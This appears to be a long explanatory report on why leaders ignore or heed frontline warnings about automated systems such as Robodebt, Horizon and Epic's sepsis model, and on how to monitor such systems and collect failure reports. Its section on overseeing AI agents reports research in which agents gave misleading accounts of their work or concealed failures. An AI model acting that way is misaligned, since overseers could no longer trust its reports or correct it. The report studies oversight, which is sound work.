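Australians on welfare reported their earnings every fortnight. Robodebt took a person's earnings from tax records, often for a whole year, and spread them evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the person had reported, the system assumed an overpayment. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Robodebt would assume she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier, the government would demand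 money she did not owe.

The first warnings about Robodebt came before the scheme began, according to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself.

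Staff at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, also objected. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who raised concerns about the lack of testing in 2014. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. According to The Canberra Times, she retired in mid-2017 after nobody acted on her warnings. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off its letters because it wanted people to respond online, which was cheaper. If the letters had included the number, staff like Taylor might have learned of more errors.

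By January 2017, leaders could not have missed the problem. The department had expanded the scheme from a trial of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, and the media were running many stories about wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, had written to the minister explaining how averaging produced these debts. The department's own figures showed that 99,404 people had debts based on averaging. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Instead, the government attacked people who complained.

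The department did pause the online system that month, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme. Leaders used the pause to respond to complaints about a clumsy process by improving how people experienced the system, but the department then went back to averaging, which was the main fault.

Australia's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system met legal requirements, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. He had relied on the department's account, so his outside review ended up protecting the scheme. The anti-corruption investigators found that one official had intentionally misled him, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal. They found no corrupt conduct by the other four people,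 including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development.

Members of an appeals tribunal ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases and kept using the method on everyone else. In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice reached the same conclusion, and nobody acted on it. The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning. It did so only after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that averaging was not enough. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

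### Horizon

Subpostmasters, who ran local post offices in Britain, kept their accounts on Horizon, Fujitsu software that sometimes showed money was missing when it was not. When subpostmasters said so, the Post Office insisted the system was accurate. Courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 of them between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The article also reports that the public inquiry found the Post Office's bosses should have known the system was faulty.

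Each subpostmaster had only one branch's figures, and a shortfall caused by software can look the same as one caused by theft. The Post Office could more easily notice a pattern because it heard from many branches. But admitting that Horizon made such errors would have cast doubt on the convictions that relied on it, and the number of those convictions grew every year. A group led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, eventually took the Post Office to court and won a ruling in 2019 that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls. In a statement from the Post Office (2025), its chair, Nigel Railton, said that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters" and that many people's choices over two decades had caused the harm. In *We apologise unreservedly*, Railton put the compensation paid so far at more than £1.2 billion, to 9,100 people.

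The inquiry has not finished explaining those choices. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. The inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the five volumes on events and decisions were still some months from completion. Horizon is therefore good evidence that an organisation can spend many years dismissing complaints from the people who use its software, but weaker evidence about why particular executives did so.

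### The Michigan sepsis alert

The alert at Michigan came from a sepsis model that Epic, a medical records software company, sells to hospitals across the United States. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses this case as an example of "dataset shift", which happens when a model performs worse because the data it receives no longer match the data its developers used. Before the pandemic, a fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. It became much less informative once wards filled with Covid patients, and Finlayson and colleagues say the model began to produce false alerts.

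Nurses at Michigan Medicine reported an excess of sepsis alerts, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI turned the alerts off, apparently without waiting for a formal study. The committee's head, Karandeep Singh (named in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*), is a doctor who studies such models. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Between three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first Covid case, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent.

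The nurses were right that there were more alerts, but the study did not test whether the extra ones were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct, and turning the alerts off could have delayed treatment. The loss was probably small, because the model was not very good even before the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an evaluation at a large academic hospital in which the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and set off alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays.

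Wong and colleagues do not report whether nurses in the other three health systems complained or how their leaders responded. That information would be valuable because the hospitals had the same model and faced the same pandemic.

Recent cases are less clear. UC Davis Health did not mention nurses' objections when it explained why it dropped the BioButton, and Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts but kept automating.

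### "AI failure loops"

Leaders may also take a warning less seriously because of who gives it. In their work on "AI failure loops", Kawakami and colleagues argue that this happens to workers whose skills society already undervalues. They reviewed research on AI in American social work, home health care and school teaching, and drew on their own fieldwork.

They describe six problems that reinforce one another. Leaders and developers misunderstand what the workers know, put managers' goals first and leave workers out of the design. They evaluate the tool in ways that favor it, make the workers use it and blame them when it fails. The failure makes the workers seem less capable, so leaders and developers respect their expertise even less when the next project starts.

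In such a loop, a complaint can count against the person who makes it. A child welfare worker in Allegheny County said the replies to feedback on the risk score implied that "we just don't actually understand algorithms". Schools and developers have similarly blamed teachers for being too old or uninterested to use classroom technology. The agency leaders described earlier reasoned in much the same way when they attributed caseworkers' doubts to poor technical knowledge.

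Doctors have more leverage because they can ignore a tool. Kawakami and colleagues describe hospitals and researchers spending millions of dollars on decision tools that doctors did not use, which gave developers a reason to start asking doctors what they needed. Home health aides, who help elderly and disabled people at home, don't have this leverage. A 2022 review found only nine studies of technology meant to support them, and in seven of those the aides were one of several groups of intended users.

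Kawakami and colleagues convincingly explain how a complaint can be turned into evidence of incompetence. But they chose examples that illustrate the idea, and they do not compare how leaders respond when a doctor and an aide report the same fault. Michigan's nurses got a quick response, while Australia's government found the answer inconvenient enough to ignore lawyers and tribunal members, despite their high status, as well as compliance officers.

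### Consultation that changes nothing

Agencies can also invite criticism, record it and carry on. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (October 2026), Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about Allegheny County's screening tool, facial recognition in Detroit and police surveillance in Oakland, California. They call the problem the "legibility trap". An agency shows that it has consulted people with records such as attendance figures and sorted comments, but it chooses the categories for those comments before anyone speaks. A request to protect people's data fits a category, but an argument that the agency shouldn't use the system at all often doesn't.

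Allegheny County's public information about its tool mentions six project meetings but doesn't record any objections raised there. In Detroit, campaigners told the city council that police facial recognition was racially biased and that the city was using it against Black residents. But the council extended the contract. One member explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool, which didn't address either objection.

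Oakland's council must consider the advice of a separate privacy commission, and find that the benefits outweigh the costs, before it approves new surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena identify four things that gave the public more influence there: a legal power to say no that existed before any dispute, an independent body, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reviews. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police had failed to hand over documents the commission requested.

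The paper is about residents rather than employees, though it draws a parallel with AI failure loops. Because it relies on documents, it could miss an objection that changed an official's mind if nobody recorded the change. A council that votes against campaigners may also have listened and disagreed. But the theory fits Robodebt's pause in January 2017 well, since the department could fix a confusing website without asking whether the debts were real.

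### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | Robodebt | Horizon | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that leaders could measure | Yes. The department had counted the averaged debts, and appeals showed that some were wrong | Partly. The losses were visible, but the Post Office blamed subpostmasters | Partly. The hospital could count alerts, but nobody had measured harm to patients |
| Someone with the power to stop it | Yes, ministers | Yes, the Post Office's leadership | Yes, the clinical AI committee |
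| Money or reputation already committed | A$1.7 billion in expected savings and a public defense of the scheme | Years of prosecutions | Little that is apparent |
| Independent confirmation | Yes, from tribunal members by 2018 | Yes, from a court in 2019 | Only after the alert was off |
| Status of those who warned | Mixed, from compliance officers to lawyers | Low. They ran branches but had little say over the software | Nurses, with a doctor heading the committee |

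Leaders' prior commitment to a system best explains why they heeded one warning and ignored the others. Robodebt's leaders had more measurable harm and more independent confirmation than Michigan's committee, yet took years longer to act. Authority doesn't explain the difference, because somebody had the power to stop the system in all three cases. Michigan's committee may have found it easier to act because its job was to supervise AI tools and it could turn the alerts back on later without admitting a scandal. Similarly, after users complained of flattery in 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days by restoring the previous version.

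Outside pressure can overcome leaders' commitment, but it seems to work only when the outsider can force a decision. Robodebt survived critical tribunal rulings because each one bound the department only in a single person's case. A Federal Court ruling on the method would have been much harder to limit to one case, and the government changed course before agreeing to one. Commonwealth Bank also kept to its announced job cuts until the union went to a tribunal.

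These causes are hard to separate with so few cases. Michigan's committee had less at stake, but it also had an easier decision because it was considering one alert in one hospital, while Australia's ministers would have had to give up a national program. A study of many complaints about similar tools could show whether commitment still matters when stopping is equally difficult.

Famous cases can also mislead because people select them for their bad outcomes. Nobody holds a public inquiry when leaders ignore a warning that turns out to be mistaken. Warnings that leaders heed in time rarely become famous either. The Michigan pause is well documented partly because Singh helped write both papers about it. Robodebt and Horizon can't show how often staff complaints are right, so they don't establish that leaders should always believe them.

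### Why leaders hesitate

Leaders hear many complaints, some of them from people who dislike a worthwhile change. Suppose a health system has 100 AI tools, of which ten do more harm than good. Staff complain about nine of the harmful tools, but also about 45 of the 90 good ones, because almost any new tool annoys somebody. A leader who withdrew all 54 would remove nine harmful tools and 45 good ones. But one in six of the tools that drew complaints is harmful, compared with one in 46 of the others, so she can use the complaints to decide which tools to check first.

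Stopping a useful tool can hurt people without their knowing it. If a hospital turns off a good sepsis alert, a patient whose treatment starts two hours late has no way to know that the software would have caught the infection sooner. An ethics review for Allegheny County similarly said there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". Pandey and Saxena object that the review did not address whether an agency should treat signs of poverty as signs of danger. Their criticism is fair, but a county that drops its tool must still decide which families to investigate, and its other methods may be worse.

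Robodebt's leaders had less of an excuse, because they could have stopped the averaging without letting every overpayment go. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, and leaders could have returned to that method while they checked the legal advice.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline staff on new programs, that managers review and answer their feedback, and that senior officials spend time in frontline jobs. Finlayson and colleagues likewise want hospitals to make reporting easy and tell clinicians what happened to their reports. These measures should help when leaders don't know about a problem. They would have helped less with Robodebt in 2017, when ministers knew about the complaints and had chosen to defend the scheme.

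Leaders could make the decision easier by agreeing, before they launch a system, on the conditions for pausing it. A hospital might agree that if the share of patients who set off an alert doubles, the AI committee will suspend the system within a week unless someone shows that the extra alerts are correct. At Michigan, such a rule would probably have led to the same result. It would be more useful where an executive has promised savings, because she would have agreed to the limit before she had anything to defend.

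## What do other forms of oversight miss, and what do frontline users miss?

A rule for pausing an AI system helps only if leadership measures something that changes when the system fails. Many common measures barely change when a failure affects few people, or when the system and the person checking it make the same mistake. Frontline users notice some of these failures, but others show up only when somebody counts thousands of cases.

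### How an average hides a bad night shift

Suppose a hospital uses a tool on 10,000 patients a year and the tool is correct for 95 percent of them, which leaves 500 errors. Only 500 of the patients come in at night, and the tool is correct for 70 percent of those. The night shift therefore has 150 errors among 500 patients, while the day shift has 350 among 9,500, an accuracy of 96.3 percent. Night patients make up 5 percent of the total but suffer 30 percent of the errors. Yet raising nighttime accuracy to the daytime level would increase the hospital's overall accuracy only from 95 to 96.3 percent.

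A night nurse who uses the tool on ten patients a shift sees about three errors per shift, while a day nurse with the same number of patients sees about one every three shifts. The director could find the problem by splitting the results by time of day, but she needs a reason to split them that way rather than by age, ward or type of scanner. A complaint from the night staff would give her that reason. An audit of 100 randomly chosen records probably wouldn't, because only about five would come from the night shift, with one or two errors among them.

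Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a gap of this kind. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits without showing clinicians the scores. Their main measure was the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. That chance was 0.89 overall, but 0.74 among patients whom triage staff had put in the most urgent category.

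In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Most of these people were probably easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis, which raises the overall figure. The weaker result for the most urgent patients may do little harm, since doctors already watch them closely. But a hospital that wants help with these patients needs to know the lower figure.

### When the answer key is doubtful

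To measure accuracy, somebody has to decide what the right answers were. Developers call these answers the "ground truth". *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* traces the term to remote sensing, where it meant measuring something at ground level instead of interpreting an image taken from far away. In medicine there is often nothing comparable to measure, so the right answer is another expert's opinion.

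For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf observed managers at a major American hospital evaluating five AI tools. Qualified experts had supplied the answers for all five, and every tool had a high accuracy score, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it out. The managers began to look into how uncertain the experts' answers were. The answers recorded the experts' conclusions, which the researchers call "know-what", but not the "know-how" that experts use to reach a judgment in practice.

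Suppose radiologists label 1,000 scans without seeing the patients' histories and get 100 wrong. If tools are scored against those labels, a tool that copies every label will score 100 percent despite being wrong about 100 patients, while a tool that gets all 1,000 scans right will score only 90 percent.

A sepsis model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined, and hospitals and researchers define it in several ways. Dutta and colleagues tested the same predictions from the same visits against three established definitions. The first gave 5,832 cases of sepsis and a model score of 0.89, the second 3,881 cases and 0.85, and the third 2,366 cases and 0.94. A supplier could honestly advertise the highest score while a critic honestly quoted the lowest.

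An evaluation can count some of a model's mistakes as correct answers. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If both the doctors and the model missed a case, the patient was recorded as not having sepsis, and the model's low score counted as correct. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which affects automated definitions generally. A nurse who looked after such a patient might know about the missed case.

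### Human review

Many organisations expect a person to catch whatever testing missed. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight required. He argues that such policies also do damage by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a tool with known faults by saying that somebody will check its output, then blame that person when the tool fails. The Veterans Affairs leaders who compared chat tools to search engines similarly left the checking to individual staff.

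Automation bias is one reason that checking fails. According to De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, it leads to errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where they act on a wrong recommendation despite having information that contradicts it. Research they review suggests that time pressure and complicated tasks make automation bias worse, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. People can also ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

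Raj Ratwani, who directs a center at MedStar Health that studies how people work with medical technology, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) that 75 percent of physicians in a simulation missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. He seems to have meant a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises that study. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, somewhat fewer than Ratwani's figure suggests. Only one physician addressed all four. Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts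 were trustworthy.

Twenty physicians from one hospital system are a small group, and they might have read more carefully if a real patient had been waiting for the answer. But they might also do worse at work, because errors may be rarer there than four in 18, and it is hard to stay alert for something that seldom happens.

If doctors checked every AI draft thoroughly, they might not save any time. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers who studied 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors report that editing AI drafts may take doctors longer than writing the replies. People who review algorithms' decisions are also "on a tight schedule", with many cases to get through, Green says in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

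Green would require evidence that human review works before an agency relies on it. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and support its oversight plan with research, and the public would then have to approve both. Public approval can become a formality, as Detroit's hearings on facial recognition suggest. The requirement for evidence is easier to meet. Before launching a drafting tool, a hospital could plant errors in five of 50 drafts, give all 50 to its own doctors and count how many of the errors they catch.

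### What an override rate can and cannot show

Leaders who can't watch every review often track the share of an AI tool's recommendations that staff reject. A high override rate can mean that staff are catching a bad tool's mistakes or that they distrust a good one. A low rate can mean that the tool is good or that staff approve whatever it produces.

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations on each of two wards, ten of them wrong on each, and both wards have an override rate of 10 percent. Staff on the first ward override the ten wrong recommendations, so all 100 decisions are right. Staff on the second ward override ten correct ones and accept the ten wrong ones, so only 80 decisions are right.

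Edits are just as ambiguous. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. Editing a draft doesn't necessarily mean reviewing it carefully, since a doctor can shorten it and make it friendlier but leave a wrong dose in place.

A tool can also help even if workers don't follow its scores more closely. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in another American county's child protection service. Teams of about five workers decided which reported families to investigate, and for some families they could consult a risk score. Children in those families had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group. Yet the teams investigated about the same share of families in both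 groups, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. A manager who measured success by how often teams agreed with the score would have thought the tool had changed nothing.

Grimon and Mills suggest, based on notes of the teams' discussions, that the score saved workers some of the effort of searching through a family's history and let them focus on what had changed. The trial was part of a research program led by one of the tool's developers, but the researchers registered the trial in advance and measured harm with hospital records that the child protection agency did not control.

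Interpreting an override rate requires checking samples of both the recommendations staff accepted and those they rejected. Agencies tend to review only the overrides, which can show when staff reject good advice but not when they accept bad advice.

### Did screeners catch the wrong scores?

A software fault in Allegheny County's child welfare tool gave researchers a rare chance to see whether frontline users notice errors in real work. The live system wrongly entered parts of some families' histories as zero, so screeners saw different scores from the ones the model should have produced. Most differences were small, but some moved a family into or out of the highest-risk group, which the county normally investigates.

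De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that screeners saw with the corrected scores for 11,802 reports. The screeners did not simply follow the tool, since families with the same displayed score had different chances of being investigated. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The investigators who then visited these families offered services to more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second, which suggests that the screeners had often been right.

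They were less good at rejecting scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the families that the tool wrongly placed in the highest-risk group, compared with 66 percent of all the families it placed there. What the caller said may have justified some of the investigations of wrongly placed families.

The screeners did better than the physicians in the message study, probably because they had more information. They could speak to the caller and open the family's original records, which the fault had not affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

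But the screeners don't seem to have discovered the fault itself. Each corrected for it in individual cases, much as nurses type in a missing allergy, without seeing that the same few inputs were repeatedly wrong. The tool showed them only a score, so they couldn't compare its inputs with the records. A routine check of the tool's live inputs against the county's database would have found the mismatch without anyone having to judge a family.

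### Whose bias does the other correct?

Cheng and colleagues found that screeners' overrides reduced the tool's racial disparities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* after the county corrected the data. If the county had followed the tool automatically, it would have investigated 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points.

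Before the county had the tool, the gap was 7.8 points. The workers kept the tool from widening it, but the gap hardly narrowed with both in place. The automatic policy would also have required investigating far more children of both races. The county may not have had the staff for that, so part of the 17.9-point gap may come from a policy it could not have carried out.

The corrected data reversed another of the original findings. In the first analysis, the tool's decisions were 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers', but in the second, the workers' decisions were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now think the data can't show which is more accurate. They add that the comparison uses the tool's targets, and that workers were trying to do something else.

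In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the tool corrected the workers in some cases and the workers corrected the tool in others. Without the tool, workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers allowed for differences in risk. With it, they investigated fewer Black children who had low scores, and the researchers found no clear increase in harm. The workers also appear to have protected Hispanic and low-income children from investigations that the score alone would have triggered. Black children were only 4 percent of the sample, so the finding about them is tentative. The researchers also had to estimate how the tool would have performed on its own, because the county could not legally let it decide.

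Frontline users are therefore not a neutral check on a biased system. Many would have been surprised to learn of the pattern in their own decisions, because each worker sees one family at a time.

### Patients whom the system never flagged

Bedside staff can notice a sepsis model's false alarms, but they can't count the patients it misses. Only an outside evaluation revealed that Epic's first model missed two thirds of sepsis patients at one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's scores in other outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is strong.

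Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version in all four. Epic's own figures, from 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

The researchers set the alert level at each site so that the model would catch 60 percent of the patients with sepsis, which means it missed the other 40 percent, or about 2,960 of 7,401 cases. Of the patients it flagged, between 13 and 26 percent had sepsis, so staff would have had to check roughly four to eight patients to find one case. A nurse would know about the false alarms, but the misses at the University of Michigan, about 540 in four months, would have been spread over many wards and shifts.

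Even this careful test left some patients out. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour, so they never had a usable score and the researchers excluded them. If they are included, the model caught about 42 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60 percent. Doctors may well have recognised many of these patients on arrival, but a director who reads only the headline figure would not know that the test excluded them.

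The alert level that caught 60 percent of cases also differed greatly between sites. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A nurse who moved from one to the other and relied on her old sense of which scores are worrying would be wrong, and she couldn't tell that from either hospital's average.

Frontline users also have trouble seeing small disparities. Suppose a tool misses a condition in 10 percent of the white patients who have it and 13 percent of the Black patients who have it. A nurse who cares for 50 such patients from each group in a year would see about five misses in one group and six or seven in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. A health system with 5,000 from each group would find about 500 misses in one and 650 in the other.

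Slow decline is also hard to notice. If a tool's accuracy falls from 95 to 89 percent over a year, a nurse who uses it 20 times a week will see extra errors at a rate of one every ten weeks in the first month, and the rate will rise a little each month after that. She may get used to it. Dutta and colleagues recalculated their model's performance every week and found no decline over five and a half months. Such a check takes little effort once a hospital has the data, but any problem with the definition of sepsis will also affect the results.

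Some causes of failure never appear in a system's output. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 American adults scenarios based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of those caused by how developers had collected data or released the product. These were members of the public imagining a fictional chatbot, so frontline users who know a system well may do better. Still, it is far easier for a caseworker to report that a score looks wrong than to explain that the training data left out people who avoid hospitals.

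### Overseeing AI agents

Most research on human review concerns one output at a time, such as a score, a scan or a draft. An AI agent takes many steps, and the person overseeing it may have to approve some of them while doing her own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce more than people can meaningfully review, and that repeated approval requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Suppose an agent asks a caseworker for approval 200 times a day. Spending ten seconds on each request would take her 33 minutes, but checking each one for two minutes would take six hours and 40 minutes.

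She might rely on the agent's own summary instead, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their work or concealed failures. They also warn that overseers lose skill as they use the system. The idea goes back to Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. This would make De-Arteaga and colleagues' question about newly hired screeners more pressing, since someone who has always worked with an agent may never learn to do the task without it.

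The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, many of them about programmers, students and pilots. It does not measure how often caseworkers or call center staff miss an agent's mistakes. Its remedies, such as rotating overseers and having them practise the task themselves, are sensible but would take some of the time the agent saves.

Specialists who approve a system before launch can miss problems that develop later. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials at six agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Data protection and security staff there could veto a project, but they usually became involved only when something triggered a review, such as a new kind of data. People at the agencies generally did not think of oversight as a task that continued after approval. If an agent began behaving badly months later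 because another department had changed a database it uses, that would not trigger a review.

Schmitz and colleagues want to move more of the continuing oversight to the departments that use the agents, with some central control. Those departments know the work best. But the officials also said that their colleagues were already overloaded and saw supervising imperfect digital tools as a burden. Agencies that give departments this job without time to do it will recreate the kind of review that Green criticises. The sample was six people, all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, so it can't show how common these problems are.

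### Matching the failure to the instrument

The pairings below are a judgment based on this evidence, since the studies did not test the instruments against each other.

| Type of failure | Instrument most likely to catch it | Why other instruments may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| An output that conflicts with facts about one person | A frontline user who knows the person and can see the original records | The facts may not be in the system's data |
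| An omission in a draft | A comparison of drafts with recordings or original messages | A reviewer sees nothing wrong on the page |
| Poor performance on one shift, ward or type of patient | Accuracy split by group, with users' complaints suggesting which groups to check | The overall average hardly changes |
| Patients whom the system never flags | A study of outcomes for all patients, flagged or not | No alert prompts anyone to look |
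| A small difference between racial or other groups | A statistical audit of many cases, covering staff decisions as well as the system's output | Each worker sees too few cases |
| A slow decline in accuracy | The same measurement repeated every week or month | Users get used to it, and approval before launch comes too early |
| Wrong or doubtful answers in the test data | Experts who compare the answers with later results or other definitions | The tool's score can be high because it repeats the mistake |
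| Faulty input data | An automatic comparison of live inputs with the original records | Users correct single cases without seeing the pattern |
| Reviewers who approve without checking | Drafts with planted errors | A low override rate looks like success |
| An agent's unwanted action in the middle of a task | A log that the agent cannot alter, which somebody has time to check | The final result or the agent's summary may look fine |

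## How can failure reports be turned into a safety signal?

The nurse in the invented clinic caught one missing allergy, but her report alone can't show whether the scribe regularly leaves out allergies. Many reports together might reveal a safety signal, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation but not to prove a fault. Staff must be willing to send the reports, and somebody must be able to tell a real pattern from one that only reflects who complained.

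### How aviation collects reports

American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since the 1970s. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed while approaching Washington. A United Airlines incident that October had foreshadowed the accident. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared the warning only within the company. *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, says United did report the incident, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, didn't know what to do with the information.

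The FAA began inviting safety reports in 1975. It decided that more people would come forward if another agency received the reports, so it gave the job to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. Suppose a pilot taxis onto a runway without permission. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

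- She did not do it deliberately.
- The event did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a report within ten days.

The FAA also promises not to use the reports themselves as evidence, except where they describe crimes or accidents. NASA forwards those reports with the names still on them. AOPA says some pilots report purely out of concern for safety and others to gain immunity.

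Each form has a strip with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions before NASA returns the strip.

The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. Two of them read each report within five working days and group reports about the same event. If they see a hazard, they send an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. One alert concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards, but said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake the area for one in use.

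NASA also shares findings with pilots through a public database and a monthly newsletter it has published since 1979. In NBAA (2012), the program's director, Linda Connell, credited the reports with leading to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical parts of a flight. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to learn and form hypotheses, sometimes from weak signals, and says it is not meant for whistleblowing or enforcement.

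### What does not carry over to AI

The FAA can offer immunity because it imposes the penalties. A nurse or call center agent who reports an AI failure mostly fears her employer or colleagues, and no national agency can promise her a fair performance review. Her employer would have to make that promise. For example, it could agree not to discipline anyone for approving a faulty output if they report it within ten days, with exceptions like the FAA's.

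Anonymity would also remove more useful information from AI reports than it does from aviation reports. NASA deletes details that could identify anyone and replaces airport names with "ZZZ" in the published reports. Many runway hazards still make sense without the airport's name, but an AI system may fail only at one clinic, with one old scanner or one note template. If that clinic has three nurses, its name and the date nearly identify the reporter. An independent office could keep the clinic's name for its own analysis and withhold it from the reporter's manager.

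Finally, immunity doesn't help people recognise what they should report. A pilot who reports her own mistake knows she made one, but a nurse may not know that an AI system wrote the note she is reading.

### Duke's flag and MedStar's "weak solution"

Two American health systems have updated their existing staff incident forms to record AI involvement. Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms. In March 2026, Nicoleta Economou, who directs its AI evaluation program, said at an event covered by Healthcare Innovation that Duke was introducing a flag for staff to mark safety events involving AI.

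*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how a clinician who understands AI and a monitor from Duke's AI governance team then join the usual review. They work with two people already responsible for the tool, a "clinical owner" and a "model owner", to find the cause. The reviewer records the cause, the severity and the potential for harm, even if nobody was hurt, and the owners fix the problem. Serious events go to the AI governance leadership.

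Duke also has a separate inbox for concerns that are not safety events, such as a tool that is awkward to use or seems unfair. The breast radiologists who found their tool's marks a waste of time had no incident to report, but they could have written to an inbox like this. But reports of the same fault may be split between the inbox and the incident reports, so somebody has to read both.

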